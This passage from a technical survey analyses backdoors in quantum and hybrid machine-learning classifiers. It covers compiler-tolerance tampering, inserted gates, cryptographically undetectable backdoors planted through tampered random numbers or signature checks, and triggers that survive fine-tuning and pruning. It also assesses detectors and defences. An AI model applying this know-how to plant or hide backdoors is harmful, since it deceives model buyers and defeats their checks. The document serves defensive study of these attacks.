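This doesn't detect QDoor, because the backdoor is in the difference that the user agreed to let the compiler introduce. The compiled circuit is within that tolerance, so a check with the same tolerance passes.

### A small difference that matters for one input

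An eight-qubit example shows how much tampering a tolerance can allow. Suppose a copy of a circuit has one extra operation at the start, which flips the last qubit if the other seven are all 1. It swaps the inputs 11111110 and 11111111 and leaves the other 254 bit strings unchanged. If the original circuit gives +1 for the first and −1 for the second, the altered copy gives −1 for the first and +1 for the second.

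The extra operation's matrix has 254 ones on its diagonal and two zeros, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U^\dagger V)}{2^8} = \frac{254}{256} \approx 0.992, \qquad F \approx 0.984.$$

If the tolerance applies to one minus the first number, the difference is 0.0078 and the altered circuit passes at 0.01. It would fail at 0.001. (*QDoor* gives a formula that limits the overlap itself, which would reject identical circuits, so it presumably means a difference like this one.)

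With amplitude encoding, the two swapped strings correspond to the last two pixels of a 16 by 16 image, in the bottom right corner. These are black in nearly all handwritten digits, so the altered circuit would classify ordinary digits as before. The change would matter most for an input with nearly all its brightness in one of those two pixels.

More tampering can fit within the same tolerance as circuits grow. With $n$ qubits the difference is $2/2^n$, or about 0.000002 for 20 qubits, but the two swapped inputs are affected as strongly as before. Compilers also tend to split large circuits into pieces and apply the tolerance to each one, so the total difference can exceed the stated tolerance.

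A worst-case measure avoids the averaging. The diamond-norm distance, which *Identity check problem for shallow quantum circuits* (2024) describes, measures how much two circuits differ on the input where they differ most. The two circuits in the example are at a distance of 2, the maximum. A tight limit on this distance would rule out strong hidden changes, but it might also reject many useful approximations.

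Trying random inputs is a weaker substitute. *Advanced Equivalence Checking for Quantum Circuits* (2020) observes that small differences between circuits often affect the whole matrix, so a few inputs may be enough to expose an accidental error. An attacker can choose a difference that affects only a few inputs. In the eight-qubit example, 100 random strings would miss both affected inputs 46% of the time.

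### How the cost grows

A full matrix for $n$ qubits has $4^n$ entries. At 16 bytes per entry, it takes 1 megabyte for eight qubits and about 18 terabytes for 20. The eight-qubit classifiers in most of these studies are therefore easy to check on a laptop, by exact equality or by the worst-case distance.

Larger circuits need methods that exploit repeated structure. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence Checking of Parameterised Quantum Circuits*, store the matrix as a decision diagram, a graph that keeps identical parts only once. They report tests on circuits with up to 65 qubits, 5,135 gates and 910 variable angles. The method may still fail on circuits of that size if they have little repetition. The general problem of checking equivalence is QMA-complete, so even a quantum computer probably can't solve all cases efficiently. However, *Identity check problem for shallow quantum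 circuits* gives fast approximations of the worst-case distance for certain circuits with few layers.

A customer who can run a circuit but not see its compiled form can also use the test in *Lightweight Detection of a Small Number of Large Errors* (2020) if the circuit is a Clifford circuit, a restricted type that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. If the machine runs a different Clifford circuit from the expected one, each run of the test has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing it, so 17 runs are enough for a 99% chance of detection. Trained classifiers are not usually Clifford circuits, but many become so if the user sets every rotation to a multiple of 90 degrees. The test might then be useful against crude gate insertion, though the user would need to try several settings, because a change can be invisible at one of them.

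### Counting gates and choosing compilers

Comparing the number of gates before and after compilation takes almost no computation, but the number also changes without tampering. A normal compiler breaks large gates into smaller ones, adds gates to move information between distant qubits, and removes unnecessary gates. It is better to compare the compiled circuit's gate count with the count the user gets by compiling the original circuit for the same machine with the same settings.

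Circuit depth, the number of steps a circuit takes when gates on different qubits run at the same time, is a poor warning sign. Roy, Das and Ghosh (2024), in *Hardware Trojans in Quantum Circuits, Their Impacts, and Defense*, added single gates to qubits while they were idle, so the depth stayed the same. QTrojan doesn't increase depth either. Roy and colleagues also found that some inputs gave the right answer despite the extra gate, so a short functional test can miss it.

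Compiling locally with trusted software removes the risk of a malicious compiler. It doesn't protect against QTrojan, which assumes a trustworthy compiler and tampers with the configuration file, or against QDoor, in which the compiler follows its instructions. A user who compiles locally still needs to check where the design and the configuration file came from.

Compiling the model with several compilers can help if the user compares the resulting circuits' matrices or predictions rather than their gates, which will differ even without tampering. But compilers that use the same approximation algorithm may activate the same backdoor, and according to *QDoor*, leading compilers did use the same algorithm in 2023. Comparing an exact compilation with an approximate one should reveal more. Jiang and Chen also suggest randomised compilation and tests on different machines, but report no results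 for either.

### Detectors of inserted gates

Several groups have trained classical models to recognise circuits with added gates without comparing them to a clean copy. None of the published results below comes from a trained quantum classifier.

Roy and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on the matrices of 50 clean circuits and 313 circuits with an extra gate, and report about 90% accuracy. That is only a small improvement on flagging every circuit, which would be right 86% of the time. For one type of gate, they report that the network caught every tampered circuit and that 88.88% of the circuits it flagged had been tampered with. These figures and the accuracy are consistent with a test on 19 circuits in which the network wrongly flagged two of the three clean ones.

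In *Trojan Attacks on Variational Quantum Circuits and Countermeasures* (2024), Das and Ghosh report a detector with an average accuracy of 98.8%. They used 813 clean circuits and 813 tampered ones for each of 12 variations. The circuits solved an optimisation problem on graphs with three to five nodes and followed a regular pattern that the added gates disrupted. A trained classifier's angles are less regular, so tampering may be harder to detect there. The detector's input was the circuit's matrix, although Jiang and Chen describe it as examining structure. It therefore could not detect added gates that cancel out, and the matrix would be far too large for 20 qubits.

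Later detectors analyze the circuit's code instead, which avoids the problem of size. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Quantum Circuits Based on CodeBERT model* (Huang, Tien and Kuo, 2026) reports 96.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 97.0% on more than 2,500 samples, with over 97.5% of tampered circuits detected. Together, these figures imply that the model wrongly flagged at least 6% of clean circuits. That many false alarms would be a nuisance for a cloud service that screens thousands of circuits a day, but a user with one suspicious circuit could follow up an alarm with an equivalence check.

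*BadQubits* (Woodring, Noureddine and Ali-Gombe, 2026) uses a language model to detect circuits that harm shared hardware, for example by swapping qubits excessively. The model detected 96.1% of harmful circuits, with an overall accuracy of 92.67%. The paper does not claim that the model can find backdoors in classifiers, but one of its comparisons is relevant. A simpler network that saw only the number of each type of gate detected 100% of harmful circuits at first. After the researchers removed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples and altered the code's syntax, the simpler network detected 17%, while the language model's rate fell to 91.2%. The detectors of inserted gates need the same kind of test, because researchers generated the tampered examples artificially and the detectors may have learned traces of that process.

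Looking for extra gates won't reveal an attack that changes only the gates' angles. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe Q-Poison, an attack that alters a hybrid model's gate parameters before deployment while training and validation accuracy stay normal. A developer who trained the model can compare the deployed angles with a copy saved after training, but the buyer of a finished model has no such copy.

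## Can any test show that a model has no backdoor?

A model can pass every check described so far and still have a backdoor, because each check detects only certain kinds of tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof covers classical classifiers, and only part of it applies to quantum ones.

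### What "undetectable" means

In the paper's example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside company. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

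How hard a backdoor is to hide depends on what the tester can see. A tester who sees only averages, such as the expected loss, knows about as much as someone who has only a validation score. Other testers can run the model on any input or read all its parameters.

The result covers every kind of classifier when the tester can only send queries. The idea comes from digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Even an operator who captures many triggered inputs can't use them to make a new one. However, someone who reads the model's code may notice the signature check.

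Hiding a backdoor from a tester who reads the parameters is harder, and the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and untrained. The attacker runs the agreed training on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with others that have a hidden regularity. For one type of network, finding that regularity would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For another type, the proof relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, finding a hidden pattern in a random graph. These backdoors are easier to copy, because anyone who compares one triggered input with the original can recover the key.

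### Which parts carry over to quantum classifiers?

The result about queries applies to a quantum classifier in the cloud, because the provider can run the signature check in ordinary software around the circuit. The provider would need a signature scheme that quantum computers can't break, and such schemes exist. The input must also be long enough to hold a signature, which typically takes at least several hundred bits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel is long enough, at 6,272 bits, but eight rotation angles with 8 bits each have only 64 bits.

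The result about parameters doesn't directly apply to a typical quantum classifier, because training adjusts all of its angles. The closest counterpart would be a model with a fixed random circuit and a trained classical step after the measurement, but nobody seems to have proved a similar result for it.

There seems to be no published quantum version of either theorem. *The Hardness of Learning Quantum Circuits and its Cryptographic Applications* (2025) studies whether quantum circuits that are hard to learn can serve as a basis for cryptography, which could be one ingredient of such a theorem. According to the paper, researchers understand this connection much less well than its classical counterpart.

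### Can a small circuit hide anything?

A defender who has the parameters of a small, purely quantum classifier can write down a complete formula for its outputs. For eight qubits with amplitude encoding, the formula for each measured output depends only on the matrix $M$ from the trigger search, which is symmetric and so has 32,896 independent entries. With angle encoding that uses each of eight values once, $3^8 = 6{,}561$ coefficients are enough. An attacker can't hide a signature check in such a formula. With two classes, the defender can even calculate the smallest change that moves a given image into the other class, at least if pixel values are unbounded.

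The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with circuit size, so it guarantees nothing for a circuit of one fixed, small size.

But the defender still has to decide what counts as a backdoor. Small changes to an image can also change a clean classifier's answer, and the formula can't distinguish a decision boundary that lies close to the digits by accident from one that an attacker put there. The defender can use clean reference models to estimate the normal range for the circuit, but a skilled attacker could design a backdoor that stays within that range.

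Ruling out a backdoor is also difficult in a hybrid model, even if its quantum circuit is small enough to simulate exactly. One of the models in *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* has about 11.2 million parameters, and only 60 of them appear to belong to the quantum circuit, so simulating the circuit would reveal almost nothing about the rest. A small circuit also doesn't help a customer who can only send queries, because the provider may be running other software around it.

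### Backdoors from poisoned labels

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model that acquires a backdoor from labelled examples has learned the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender who has as many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

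Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

The argument doesn't depend on the type of model, so it should also hold for quantum classifiers. It seems to cover HarmQ, which adds the same wave to randomly chosen images, but it doesn't cover Q-DIBA, whose attacker optimises the triggers together with the model and uses quantum states as an extra training signal.

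Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, though, so it doesn't help a buyer who has never seen one. If HarmQ's attacker poisoned 5% of the roughly 24,800 training images of the digits 0 to 3, a defender would need about 1,200 triggered images to match that number. A defender who had even a few, and knew what they were, would already know about the backdoor.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

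*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when it reaches the model. In the paper's game, the attacker first chooses a clean function. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger, and the attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs in total. The defender sees either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could make detection impossible.

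The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's answers to a small random sample of inputs. The sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the new model should give the original answer for the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

With unlimited computing time, this works reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way. For two-class circuits with amplitude encoding on eight qubits, it is at most 32,896. At that upper bound, the constants in the proof imply that 99% confidence would require the two functions to differ on fewer than about one input in 50 million. Even a VC dimension of 240 would require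 them to differ on fewer than one in 360,000.

The known quantum backdoors are far outside this range when the backdoored model is compared with a separately trained clean one. The ten-layer HarmQ circuit loses 0.55 points of clean accuracy, so it must disagree with the clean model on at least one clean image in about 180. HarmQ's attacker also chose the wave deliberately, whereas the theorem requires a random trigger. The voting strategy might still catch some triggered images, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

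Christiano and colleagues show that when computing time is limited, a defence exists for every class of models that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Circuits that sort amplitude-encoded images into two classes should be learnable in this way, since learning one amounts to finding a linear boundary in the space of products of pairs of pixel values. But if one-way functions exist and attackers can scramble programs so that any two that behave the same way look alike, no efficient defence works for all models that can run arbitrary programs. Large quantum circuits can run any ordinary program, so the same obstacle should apply to them.

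### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) query the suspect model at random inputs and use its outputs to work out the answer for the input of interest.

Suppose the correct answer is nearly a linear function of the input. To estimate it at a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through that input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. Because the points are chosen at random, each one on its own looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can rarely influence the result.

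The guarantee holds only if the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of certain simple functions of bits, such as shallow decision trees. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed. In the basic linear method, for example, the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. Handwritten digits do not obviously meet either condition.

A quantum classifier with amplitude encoding shows why these conditions matter. Multiplying a measured output by the image's total squared brightness gives an exact quadratic function of the pixels, and three points on a line determine that function's values along the line. A defender who used the polynomial version of the method would therefore get back the circuit's original answer, including any backdoor. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the model to be accurate on most of the region from which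 the method draws its random points. A digit classifier doesn't meet that requirement, since it is accurate only on digits and almost no random arrangement of pixels is a digit.

The basic linear method can also magnify errors by up to 20 times the number of input values. With 256 pixels, getting an answer within 0.1 of the correct one would require the model's own answers to be accurate to within 0.00002 for most inputs. For a single query, measuring a qubit's average that precisely takes about 2.6 billion shots, or three days at 10,000 shots per second.

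Randomised smoothing is a simpler defence in which the defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this limits the effect of small triggers under certain smoothness conditions, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs, in which case averaging over it doesn't help.

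For amplitude encoding, smoothing may do almost nothing. If the noise $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for each pixel, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+\eta)^{\mathsf T}M(x+\eta)\big] = x^{\mathsf T}Mx + \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(M),$$

and the last term is zero when $M$ describes the average of a single qubit. The noise also makes the image brighter overall, which shrinks all the outputs by about the same factor. If the class with the highest average wins, the prediction for a triggered image should hardly ever change.

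### What fine-tuning has achieved

The two 2026 attack papers by Zhang and colleagues test fine-tuning, in which the defender keeps training the finished model on clean data. An epoch is one pass through that data. All the results below are for simulated eight-qubit circuits on MNIST digits.

| Epochs | HarmQ: clean accuracy | HarmQ: attack success | Q-DIBA: clean accuracy | Q-DIBA: attack success |
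|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.78% | 99.95% | 95.33% | 96.78% |
| 5 | 93.32% | 92.92% | 95.98% | 94.43% |
| 10 | 93.75% | 88.33% | 96.05% | 95.24% |
| 15 | 93.97% | 84.82% | 96.07% | 93.11% |
| 20 | – | – | 96.00% | 91.14% |

Fine-tuning weakened both backdoors but removed neither. HarmQ's attack success fell by 7.0, 4.6 and 3.5 points in successive blocks of five epochs, so most of it would probably have survived a few more epochs. An attacker whose trigger works 84.82% of the time can also try again, and if the attempts are independent, at least one of two succeeds about 98% of the time.

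Zhang and colleagues argue in the Q-DIBA paper that a small amount of retraining on clean data is enough to remove a fixed trigger. Their HarmQ result contradicts this, because HarmQ's trigger is a fixed wave and retraining did not fully remove the backdoor. Neither paper gives the size of the clean dataset or the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the angles. A higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor, perhaps while reducing accuracy.

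Fine-tuning has only an indirect effect on a backdoor because clean images don't contain the trigger. For an image $x$ with a wave $t$, the circuit's output before rescaling is

$$(x+t)^{\mathsf T}M(x+t) = x^{\mathsf T}Mx + 2\,x^{\mathsf T}Mt + t^{\mathsf T}Mt.$$

Training on clean data directly corrects only the first term. The other two also change because they depend on the same angles, but nothing pushes them towards the right answer.

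Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any ordinary neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, doesn't change it. This technique could apply to the classical layers of a hybrid model. The attacker has to redesign the network, though, so the technique doesn't directly threaten a customer who has specified every gate of a quantum circuit. A defender should also be suspicious of a model that doesn't change at all during fine-tuning.

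### Why rising accuracy can mislead

After 15 epochs of fine-tuning on clean data, the HarmQ model's accuracy on clean images had risen by 1.19 percentage points, but the trigger still worked on more than five out of six images. Extra training on clean data can improve a model whether or not it has a backdoor, so a defender who sees only the higher accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that fine-tuning had repaired the model.

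Accuracy is also a poor guide to when to stop. The Q-DIBA model's clean accuracy rose 0.65 points in the first five epochs and then hardly changed. A defender who kept the version with the highest clean accuracy would choose the one from epoch 15, against which 93.11% of attacks succeeded. The version from epoch 20 had a weaker backdoor but slightly lower accuracy.

After 15 epochs of fine-tuning, the HarmQ model scored 93.97%, above the clean model's 92.92%, so comparing their scores would no longer raise suspicion.

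### Pruning the hybrid model

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem unnecessary for clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. In a 2024 study of hybrid models, Guo and colleagues tried this against their colour-shift trigger, removing between 10% and 90% of the neurons. Attack success stayed above clean accuracy at every pruning rate, and they concluded that pruning had failed.

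That criterion is weak. A badly damaged network that assigned every image to the target class would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10% on ten classes, even if it no longer responded to the trigger. The paper shows the results only in a graph. It also reports choosing neurons by the $L_1$ norm, a measure of total size, although it describes the standard method as using their average activity. A different selection might have worked better.

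No published work seems to have tested pruning on a purely quantum classifier. Such a classifier has no neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Removing a gate usually changes the output for every input, so a defender would have less reason to expect that the backdoor is in a part the model doesn't need.

### What full retraining would guarantee

A defender with enough trusted data can discard the suspect model and train a new one from random angles. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat this as the obvious fallback, and any cleverer method has to use fewer resources than it does. Retraining an eight-qubit circuit in a simulator takes little compute. HarmQ's original training took 10 epochs, fewer than the 15 epochs of fine-tuning that left its backdoor working.

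Full retraining removes any backdoor that exists only in the supplier's parameters, even one that no test could have found. This guarantee holds only if the defender reuses none of those parameters, including those in a hybrid model's classical layers, which Guo and colleagues' backdoor depended on. The defender should also generate the random starting values independently, because the undetectable backdoor in the 2022 paper came entirely from tampered random numbers.

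Retraining doesn't help against the backdoors in Jiang and Chen's survey that depend on the circuit design, the compiler or the machine's noise. Correct labels also don't make the data trustworthy, because some attacks add a trigger only to images that already belong to the target class.

A retrained model may also respond to a trigger as strong as the HarmQ wave by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a clean model assigns images with the wave to the target class, so it is unclear how much of the 84.82% that remained after fine-tuning comes from the planted backdoor.
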